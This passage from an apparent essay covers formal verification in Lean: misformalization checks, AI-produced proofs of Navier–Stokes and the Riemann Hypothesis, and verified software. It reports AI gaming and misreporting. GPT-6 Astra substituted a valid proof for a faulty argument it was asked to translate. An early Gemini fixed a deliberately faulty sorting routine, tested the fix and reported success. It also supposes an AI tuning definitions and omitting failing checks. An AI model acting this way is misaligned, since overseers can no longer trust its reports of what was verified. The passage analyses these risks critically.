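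The examples also serve as checks on one another. The team proved that the real numbers are a complete ordered field and that all such fields are isomorphic. The first proof would have been impossible if Lean's version of "complete ordered field" were so strong that nothing satisfied it, and the second if it were so weak that the rational numbers did.

Elsewhere the team proved that a definition is equivalent to a familiar one. They had used very general machinery to define sheaves, which are rules for gluing local data together. In an example, they proved that this definition holds if and only if the condition a mathematician would expect also holds, and they wrote out that condition in about a dozen lines of Lean. The reader can check the familiar condition, and the kernel guarantees that it is equivalent to the definition used in the theorem.

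Proving that Ext is nonzero in one known case would be enough to rule out a definition that always returns 0. For ordinary abelian groups, for example, Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ) has two elements. Subtler mistakes would still be possible. The team also chose its own examples, so a careful reader should consider which ones are missing.

### Review and correction in large collections

Reviewers can't give this much attention to each of the 7,559 statements in Google DeepMind's collection of open problems. According to *Formal Conjectures*, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics have to review every contribution. Maintainers of Mathlib and other specialists also audited the initial set before its release in May 2025. Most of the recent submissions involve AI tools, and reviewers also increasingly use language models to compare the Lean code with the source.

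Contributors should include tests with every new definition. The collection has 2,144 statements that serve as sanity checks and 608 that develop the basic theory of a definition, together more than a third of the total. About 98 percent of them have proofs in the collection. An unproved check gives little assurance, since the definition may not satisfy it.

DeepMind's prover AlphaProof also attempts new submissions before reviewers accept them, and regularly searches the rest of the collection for proofs and disproofs. When people inspect its results, they mostly find misformalizations. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Problem 918, where the words "at most" were missing from the source.

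In another case, a missing word made a hypothesis impossible to satisfy. Problem 128 asks whether a graph on n vertices must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least half of the vertices has more than n²/50 edges. An induced subgraph keeps all the edges between the chosen vertices. The catalogue omitted "induced". Without it, the condition also applied to subgraphs with no edges, so no graph could satisfy it and the answer was trivially "yes".

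Correcting the formal version can also improve the original question. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime to the power k − 2 divides them. Several attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed more conditions. One is that no prime to that power divides every value of f, because otherwise the answer is trivially "no". The catalogue now includes these conditions.

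Even with all this checking, the later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. To keep scores comparable, the maintainers never change a released snapshot, so a known error stays in that version and is corrected only in the next one. Anyone who relies on a proof of one of these statements should check which version it proves and whether someone has corrected the statement since.

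A statement that people wrote and reviewed before a proof existed has the advantage that nobody can have adapted it to the proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. He said he had found the counterexample using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The collection already contained a formal version of the conjecture, and a Lean proof that this version is false confirmed the result.

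### FrontierMath Erdős

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that depends heavily on this earlier work. An AI system has to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The statements of 50 came from DeepMind's collection. An AI pipeline at the research organisation Epoch AI translated the other 18, and Thomas Bloom reviewed each translation. Bloom maintains the catalogue of Erdős's problems, so few people are better placed to judge what they mean.

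For the 50 existing statements, Bloom chose the version that best represented the problem when there were several. Adamczewski and Bloom don't describe him reviewing these 50 statements afresh, as he did the 18. If the 50 had errors at the rate found in the audit, about seven would be unfaithful and one or two would be easier than intended. This estimate is crude because the audit covered solved problems and simple supporting statements from an older snapshot, and Bloom would probably have noticed some errors while choosing.

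Adamczewski and Bloom say a user still has to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. Their list leaves out the 68 statements, which the user also has to trust to mean what was intended.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists these solutions and mentions no corrected statements. This is only mildly reassuring, because the page isn't meant to record errors.

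Bloom's explanations of individual solutions are better evidence. Problem 74 is about infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable, meaning that any n of the vertices become two-colourable after removing at most f(n) edges. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this in Lean. Its formal theorem shows only that, for some slowly growing f, every such graph is three-colourable. Bloom worked through the argument and thinks it gives an explicit rate for f, about log n / log log n. A proof that exploited a mistake in the formal statement would be unlikely to give a sharper answer to the intended question.

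Understanding the proof can help confirm that the statement means what was intended, even though the kernel can check the proof's validity without it. *Formal Conjectures* notes that the risk of misformalization remains until there is a full proof, but a proof that nobody understands doesn't remove that risk either. Only 42 percent of the statements of solved research problems in the collection have any known formal proof.

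### The comparison that remains

All the tests above compare one formal object with another, but an intention, as Pollack observed, exists only in people's heads. If someone writes the intention in Lean so that a program can compare it with the theorem, a person still has to decide whether the new statement expresses the intention. Equivalence proofs are useful because they let people check whichever version is easiest to read.

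Sometimes the intention itself is unclear. Problem 741 involves the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the fraction of numbers that belong to it. This fraction may not approach a single value as one counts further, so mathematicians also use an upper density and a lower density, which always exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the version for exact density and proved the version for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. The catalogue marks the problem as solved. Lean can't determine which version Erdős meant, and he died in 1996. Where a problem in the benchmark had several possible readings, Bloom chose the one he thought best captured its spirit, so he was partly deciding what the question should be.

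The Liquid Tensor Experiment also required this kind of judgement. Clausen and Scholze keep their objects within ordinary set theory by limiting the size of certain sets. The Lean version uses Lean's hierarchy of types, which is closer to a related theory by Clark Barwick and Peter Haine, so the formal theorem is not a literal copy of the original. Experts had to decide that the difference was acceptable, and the team documented it so that others could disagree.

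The judgement of whether a formal statement means what was intended can't be automated, but readers should at least be able to see how it was made. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a registry called Palomar, which stores a fixed version of a Lean project with a readable formal statement and an informal description. Comparator checks that the proof proves the formal statement, and a separate check, assisted by a language model, compares that statement with the description. Users of the result can see which kind of check supports which claim. The second check can still fail in all the ways that language models fail as judges.

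### Is this a smaller task than refereeing?

Some human judgement is arguably acceptable because so little of it remains. The Kepler conjecture is an example. After five years, referees were still only 99 percent certain of Hales's original proof, but the formal statement and the definition of a packing take up fewer than a dozen lines, and a mathematician could read them, with the remaining standard definitions, in an afternoon. The same is true of most questions about whole numbers. The reader also doesn't have to follow the proof, which is the exhausting part of refereeing.

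The reply is weaker when a statement rests on many new definitions. Suppose 1 percent of new definitions still contain an error after review, and the errors are independent. A theorem that depends on five new definitions has about a 5 percent chance of relying on at least one faulty definition. With 300 definitions, the chance is about 95 percent. Some of these errors would be harmless, but it can take real mathematical work to find out which.

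In the discussion about standards, Timothy Chow pointed out that many people know what a famous conjecture means and can check its formal version once for everybody, while few people know a lemma in a new preprint that well. He thinks an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the text, even with a cooperative author. Elliot Glazer imagined a referee reviewing a paper that leaves one technical lemma to Lean, and doubted that there was currently better advice than to consult a Lean expert. The expert would also need to understand the lemma, and finding such a person may be harder than finding someone to read an ordinary proof.

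Definitions in a new theory are harder to check than long definitions of familiar concepts. The tests for weird numbers work because people already know that 70 is weird and 8 is not. A definition of the real numbers can be checked against a characterisation that every mathematician learns. If the author has just invented a concept, there may be no known examples, no expected theorems and nobody who could write an independent definition.

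If one AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, it can adjust the definitions until the theorem becomes provable. It can also supply dozens of sanity checks with valid proofs and omit the one that would fail. In the weird-number file, it could prove that 12 and every perfect number are semiperfect but leave out the check on 8, which would fail.

A partial remedy is to have someone else choose the tests before seeing the definitions, just as Comparator's user writes the theorem before seeing the proof. This is practical when the AI system is formalising concepts other people already know. When it has invented the concepts, outsiders can't say in advance how they should behave. They must first learn the theory well enough to judge whether its definitions are right, which is much of a referee's work.

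## Two AI proofs too long to read: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs for two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On September 8, OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations together with a Lean proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis and a four-page note. Few people, if any, have followed either argument from beginning to end. Those who believe the theorems do so mainly because of the Lean proofs, so it is important that the formal statements match the original problems.

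### The Navier–Stokes problem and its external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an external force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

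Charles Fefferman's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem for the Clay Institute lists four alternative statements. A proof of any one is eligible for the prize, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*.

| Alternative | Space | Claim | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | Every smooth start leads to a smooth solution for all time | None |
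| B | Periodic (the pattern repeats in every direction) | Same as A | None |
| C | Unbounded | For some smooth start and smooth force, no such solution exists | Allowed |
| D | Periodic | Same as C | Allowed |

OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that one group had a proof of C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents ran on an unreleased model, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the Lean version afterwards.

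A and C could both be true, because A is about fluids with no external force and C allows one. The fluid in OpenAI's example starts at rest and would stay at rest without the force, so the proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force. OpenAI can fairly claim to have resolved the prize problem as the Clay Institute worded it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* is also right that the published details narrow the claim.

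The problem is still hard when a force is allowed, as long as the force must stay smooth. As OpenAI explains in its paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, anyone can write down a velocity that blows up and define the force f as whatever balances the equation. For example, a small swirl's speed could grow like 1/(1 − t) while its radius shrinks like 1 − t. At t = 0.9, the swirl is ten times as fast and a tenth as wide as it was at t = 0. Its energy, proportional to the square of the speed times the volume, has fallen to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 of the original. At t = 1 the velocity becomes infinite while the energy stays finite, but the force needed to sustain the motion also becomes infinite. In OpenAI's construction, the infinite parts of the equation cancel, so the remaining force and all its derivatives stay finite through t = 1.

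If a formal statement required the force f to be smooth only for t < 1, one could therefore use the swirl to prove it in a few lines. Someone checking the Lean theorem has to look for this sort of mistake in the conditions on f.

According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page that introduces its Lean files, the theorem for unbounded space is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. This matches C, and the theorem for periodic space matches D. The paper's main theorem is more detailed. In it, the fluid starts from rest, the force acts only within a bounded region and for a limited time, and the velocity becomes unbounded at t = 1.

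One solution that breaks down is not quite enough to prove C, because another solution might stay smooth. The paper therefore includes a uniqueness lemma, which states that any smooth solution with bounded energy, the same starting conditions and the same force must agree with OpenAI's solution until t = 1. Its speed would then grow without limit inside a bounded region as t approaches 1, which is impossible for a solution that stays smooth for all time.

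The Lean files come with instructions for checking them with Comparator. OpenAI published the formal statement at the same time as the proof, so a sceptical user should read that statement closely or write another one. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, thought that an error in coding the problem was more likely than a bug in Lean, and presumed that people had already checked for such an error. That is probably true for such a famous result, but a presumption is weaker evidence than the documented comparison later made for the Riemann Hypothesis.

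### A paper and a Lean proof that do not match

On October 6, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof is not a translation of the proof in the paper. They gave two detailed examples.

Lemma 8.6 in the paper is about a function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. The task is to find a function whose rate of change in a certain direction is F, and to bound how rough that function can be. In the paper, bounding m derivatives of that function requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires bounds on m + 5.

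The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split F into waves of different frequencies k. Taking m derivatives of the answer multiplies a wave by up to about (1 + |k|)ᵐ, and solving for the answer can multiply it by a further 1 + |k|. Each bounded derivative of F divides the estimate by the same factor. With m + 4 derivatives, the estimate for each wave is

(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)⁻³,

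and in two dimensions these terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a general result that needs the exponent −4, which takes one more derivative.

The Lean lemma is weaker because it requires more of F. This doesn't affect the final theorem, since F has derivatives of every order and the kernel accepted the theorem with the weaker lemma. The paper's short argument for m + 4 also looks sound to a human reader, but Lean has not checked it, so anyone who cites the paper's version in later work cannot point to Lean as support.

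The other example is in the uniqueness lemma. Let w be the difference between two supposed solutions. To prove that w is zero, one has to bound the effect of the pressure at a distance of about R from the origin. The paper's bound is

(C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)],

where B measures the size of w in the region and C does not depend on R. The bound in Lean is

C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)],

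where A measures how steeply w varies. The paper's bound has no A in it, and one cannot recover it from the Lean bound.

Here the paper and the Lean proof use different arguments. The paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps to recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem. A plausible reason is that a paper can cite any known theorem, whereas in Lean somebody first has to prove any theorem that the library doesn't contain.

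Hansen's team also gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial is 1. Astra was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was correct.

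This happens because the test for success is whether the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem. A system that keeps revising its Lean code until it passes can replace any step of the original argument, and must replace steps that are wrong. Hansen's team also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Their argument concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to compare one particular paper with its code. GPT-6 Astra found both of the Navier–Stokes discrepancies in just over three minutes each when the researchers asked about those passages, though they then had to confirm its findings by hand.

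### Why this is different from proving the wrong theorem

In a misformalization, the formal statement differs from the intended one. If OpenAI's Lean theorem had the wrong condition on the force, we would learn nothing about the Clay problem from the kernel's acceptance. Hansen's team found no such error. They found that the Lean proof uses different steps from the paper, but the kernel checks the Lean proof without using the paper.

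If the formal statement matches C and the Lean proof is valid, then C is true even if every page of the paper contains a mistake. The paper could also be entirely correct, in which case the Lean proof is a second proof of the same theorem. Hansen's team make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They conclude only that it needs the same scrutiny from referees as any other paper.

Hansen thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. This is believable, since a different model wrote the Lean version, but OpenAI is then conceding the main point, that the Lean proof may not be the one in the paper. OpenAI describes its files as formalizations "of the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate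 if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily take it to include the lemmas.

The distinction matters most to people who want to use the methods. The Lean theorem is enough for someone who only needs to know that C is true, but anyone adapting Lemma 8.6 to another equation is relying on the paper. Terence Tao's warning about AI prose applies to the paper, which would sound just as confident if the lemma were false.

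### The Riemann Hypothesis: code first, explanation later

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

There is exactly one way to extend this function smoothly to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

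Alpöge began working on the Riemann Hypothesis in earnest on October 6, and found the decisive combination of methods with Anthropic's model Claude on November 15. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

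He published no readable proof, only an outline in his note. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable. In a footnote, he warns that his account of Claude's part, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to settle any doubts. The note therefore cannot give the false impression, as the Navier–Stokes paper can, that a machine has checked its prose.

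### A definition that was there beforehand

Alpöge did not have to write his own formal statement. Mathlib already contained this definition:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis begins with an arbitrary complex number s and three assumptions about it. First, the zeta function is zero at s. Second, s is not a trivial zero, meaning that no natural number n satisfies s = −2(n + 1). (Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on.) Third, s is not 1. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2.

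Two of the traps from earlier sections could have mattered here. The first is division. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean reads `1 / 2` as a real number too and gets one half. In the natural numbers it would have been 0, which would have put the zeros on the wrong line. The second is the value at s = 1. The zeta function is undefined there, but a Lean function has to return something for every input, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.98. Since this isn't zero, the condition s ≠ 1 makes no difference, but it would have protected the statement if the value had been zero.

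Most of the meaning is hidden in `riemannZeta`. A careless author might have defined it by the infinite sum alone:

```lean
def badZeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / ((n : ℂ) + 1) ^ s
```

Lean gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge in the required sense. The sum in `badZeta` fails to converge whenever the real part of s is 1 or less, so `badZeta` would be zero at points such as s = 0.3, and the "Riemann Hypothesis" stated with it would be false. Restricting the statement to numbers with real part greater than 1 would make it vacuous, because the zeta function has no zeros there.

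Mathlib's definition of the zeta function uses a technical construction that few readers would want to go through. They don't need to, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it has a complex derivative everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem of complex analysis guarantees that only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1. The Liquid Tensor team used the same method for the real numbers.

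*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this part of Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis. The paper appeared more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted the definition to fit their proof. A program can check whether they proved that exact statement. The library's developers had also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and an error in the basic definitions would probably have obstructed that proof.

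A statement written in advance can still be wrong. DeepMind's prover found many flaws in conjectures that people had formalised in good faith, and Claude could in principle have found one in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT addressed this by checking that Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Such statements can be much more elementary. For instance, Guy Robin showed in 1984 that the hypothesis holds exactly when the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · log log n for every n above 5,040, where γ is about 0.577. A flaw in the definition of the zeta function would normally prevent mathematicians from deriving an inequality like this.

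### The certification, step by step

According to one early report, the checks were expected to take weeks. On November 21, one day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the certificate (Mint, 2026). Sutherland kept a public log of his own checks.

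The work began with building the library, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Every file compiled without errors. The library depends directly only on Mathlib, so there was no other library to inspect. Dozens of people built it independently and got the same proof file, according to *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* by the Slovak news agency TASR, which cites the Associated Press. Identical results make it unlikely that anyone's computer had been tampered with or had made a random error, but they would not reveal malicious code that behaved the same way on every machine.

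To deal with that possibility, the communities ran several proof checkers on an inert export, like the one Comparator uses. Mint lists Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and third-party programs in other languages. In Sutherland's tests, nanoda accepted the whole export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, although five at first exceeded a step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it.

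The communities gave particular weight to con-leche and con-ron because both have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Those correctness proofs rest on assumptions, so they are not an absolute guarantee, but a false proof would now have to exploit a flaw in every one of these programs. The Collatz "disproof" got past two programs, one of which was out of date.

Mathematicians doubted the Collatz "disproof" partly because they believe the conjecture. But most of them already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for trillions of zeros, so a bogus proof of it would not have looked suspicious, and all confidence in the proof had to come from the checks.

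They also had to establish what the code proves. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that its five main theorems match the intended statements, and the communities confirmed that one of these theorems is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, unchanged. unwire.hk, a Hong Kong technology site, reports from Sutherland's log that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A theorem can depend only on those axioms and still have an extra assumption written into it, so the statements had to be compared as well.

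The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that some of Sutherland's runs were still unfinished on November 22. He was rechecking the full export with the official kernel and checking the whole process from beginning to end. These runs were extra precautions, because the official kernel had already accepted the modules one by one.

The other main theorems include a version of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. It applies to all Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not to the wider classes of functions that other versions cover. Anyone who uses the result has to check that it includes the functions they need. In the 1970s Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that works if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, which is what Alpöge's theorem states. Christopher Hooley's conditional proof of a conjecture by Emil Artin needs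 the hypothesis for other functions, so it remains conditional.

### Statement, proof and exposition

These cases can be compared with Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, the manuscripts OpenAI released in October, and OpenAI's later work on a third Millennium problem.

| Result | Formal statement | Formal proof | Exposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, C and D | Published by OpenAI with the proof | Complete, and prepared for Comparator | 166-page AI-written paper whose argument partly differs from the code |
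| Riemann Hypothesis | Written by other people before the proof | About 17 million lines, accepted by several checkers | Four-page note with an outline |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Needs only whole numbers, addition and powers | About 13 million lines | Proof already known to specialists |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Lean versions for 300 of 719 main results | Same 300 | AI-written text for all of them |
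| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | None announced | None announced | 1,147 pages, not yet released |

Fermat's Last Theorem is the easiest to accept because people had understood the proof for decades. Formalising it only made an accepted result more secure. Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity noted that the formalisation "hardly caused a stir".

Of the published results, the 419 manuscripts without a Lean version have the least support, because readers have only the AI's text to rely on. These texts can contain ordinary mistakes, like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts.

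OpenAI said on October 26 that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI is keeping the proof private while a committee of five physicists checks it. Outsiders cannot yet check this claim, whereas anyone with a suitable computer could check Alpöge's the day he made it.

Of the two main cases, the Riemann Hypothesis has the stronger formal statement but the weaker exposition, which suits the way mathematicians will use it. Many theorems in number theory assume the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and those that need only the version for Dirichlet characters became unconditional at once, without anyone having to understand the proof. A breakdown of the forced Navier–Stokes equations has fewer consequences of this kind. Mathematicians hoped that a solution would bring new tools for understanding fluids, and they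 can get these only from a proof they can follow.

### What mathematicians say is missing

Mathematicians told NPR that they believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, but so far they have not been able to follow it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract "any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the paper could help the field after serious rewriting, but says that at present it "doesn't teach us much" (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). A reader of the blog Computational Complexity linked to a post by Tao and commented that OpenAI had solved the problem without advancing the science. Another objected that people could have said the same about Grigori Perelman, who solved the only Millennium problem solved before this one.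 The reply was that Perelman introduced techniques that others went on to use.

Kevin Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society on October 29 that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Hindustan Times quotes him to argue that the companies risk causing needless confusion if they do not check that a proof's Lean code matches the ideas behind it.

Formal proofs may have made it easier to postpone the explanation. The Computational Complexity post describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp that lets authors claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can understand. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked with Alpöge on related fluid equations, held back one result because its Lean verification was unfinished. Requiring a machine check before an announcement is a good habit, but if the authors then lose interest in the write-up, someone else will have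 to reconstruct the ideas from millions of lines of code.

Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explaining the methods. Any such exposition will face the difficulty that Hansen's team described. The kernel checks only the code, so people will have to check the explanation themselves, even if it follows the same route. The proof is correct but not yet understood. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects a proof that is both to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

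The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

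## Programs and safety claims, where the specification is the hard part

Mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis means, and Mathlib contains a formal statement of it. Most programs have no such statement, so somebody has to write a specification, a formal description of what the program must do, before anyone can prove the program correct.

### Proving a sorting routine correct

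A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs that the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. Computer scientists write {P} C {Q} for the claim that if the precondition P holds when the program C starts, the postcondition Q holds when it finishes.

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers. Every list is a legitimate input, so no precondition is necessary, and an obvious postcondition is that the output is in increasing order. Lean accepts this program and proof:

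```lean
def badSort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`badSort` ignores its input and returns the empty list, which counts as sorted because it has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Weaker clauses still leave loopholes. If the output only had to contain the same distinct numbers as the input, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

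| Clause added to "the output is in order" | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| It has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It contains the same numbers, ignoring repeats | [1, 3] |
| Both of these | [1, 1, 3] |
| It is a rearrangement of the input | None |

Here is a program that does sort, with the full specification as its theorem. `Perm` is Lean's name for a rearrangement.

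```lean
def place (x : ℕ) : List ℕ → List ℕ
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: place x ys

def isort : List ℕ → List ℕ
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => place x (isort xs)

theorem isort_correct (xs : List ℕ) :
    (isort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (isort xs).Perm xs
```

`isort` sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and uses `place` to insert the first number before the earliest one that is at least as large. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is already sorted. If `isort` works on the rest of a list, then inserting the first number keeps the numbers in order, adds that number once and loses nothing, so `isort` works on the whole list too. The proof covers every list, not only the ones somebody tested.

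The theorem doesn't cover speed. A program that tried every ordering until it found the right one would satisfy the same specification, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

### From the formal model to the running program

A theorem about `isort` applies to a function in Lean. If users run a Python version instead, someone has to show that the two behave alike. An AI system can confuse two versions of a program. The post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a case in which an early version of Google's Gemini had to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting routine. Gemini corrected the routine, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

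Numbers in the model can also behave differently from numbers in the program. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, so n + 1 is always greater than n, but a 32-bit counter returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295. Some encryption methods become insecure if a program uses the same message number twice, and a proof about natural numbers would not cover the counter's return to 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes a fault of this kind in hpke-rs, an encryption library.

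Writing the program in Lean itself removes the translation, but the result still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system and the processor. A mathematician relies on such a platform only while the checker runs, and can rerun the proof on another, whereas a program relies on its platform every time it runs. The RowHammer attack, for example, changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby locations, and no ordinary model of a program allows for this. A specification could include the chip's behaviour, but it would be much longer, and people would have to check all of it.

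### Bugs around a verified compression library

In early 2026, Kim Morrison used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to build lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. The work took about 660 AI sessions over two months (*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, 2026). One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original. In a March talk, Leonardo de Moura described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input" (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*).

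Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. lean-zip does compress, and it passed zlib's test suite. But the theorem applies only to data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send any file.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes having Claude look for bugs in the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have stopped looking if the code was presented as flawless. Claude used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside that code.

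The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, and it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the runtime gets 23. It then reserves about 23 bytes and allows the program to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if it lists an enormous size for its contents. The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which no theorem covered. That part requests as much memory as the file specifies and can crash.

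Some programmers objected that the article's title suggests a faulty proof, when both bugs were outside the proofs. Others replied that people run the whole program, so a crash or a security hole matters to them wherever it is. The objection is right about the proof, but anyone who hears that a library is correct "for every possible input" will assume the claim covers the whole library.

The experiment is also good evidence for verification. A 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified compiler, similarly found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

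### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen's cryptographic library libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. On February 5, 2026, the auditing firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries.

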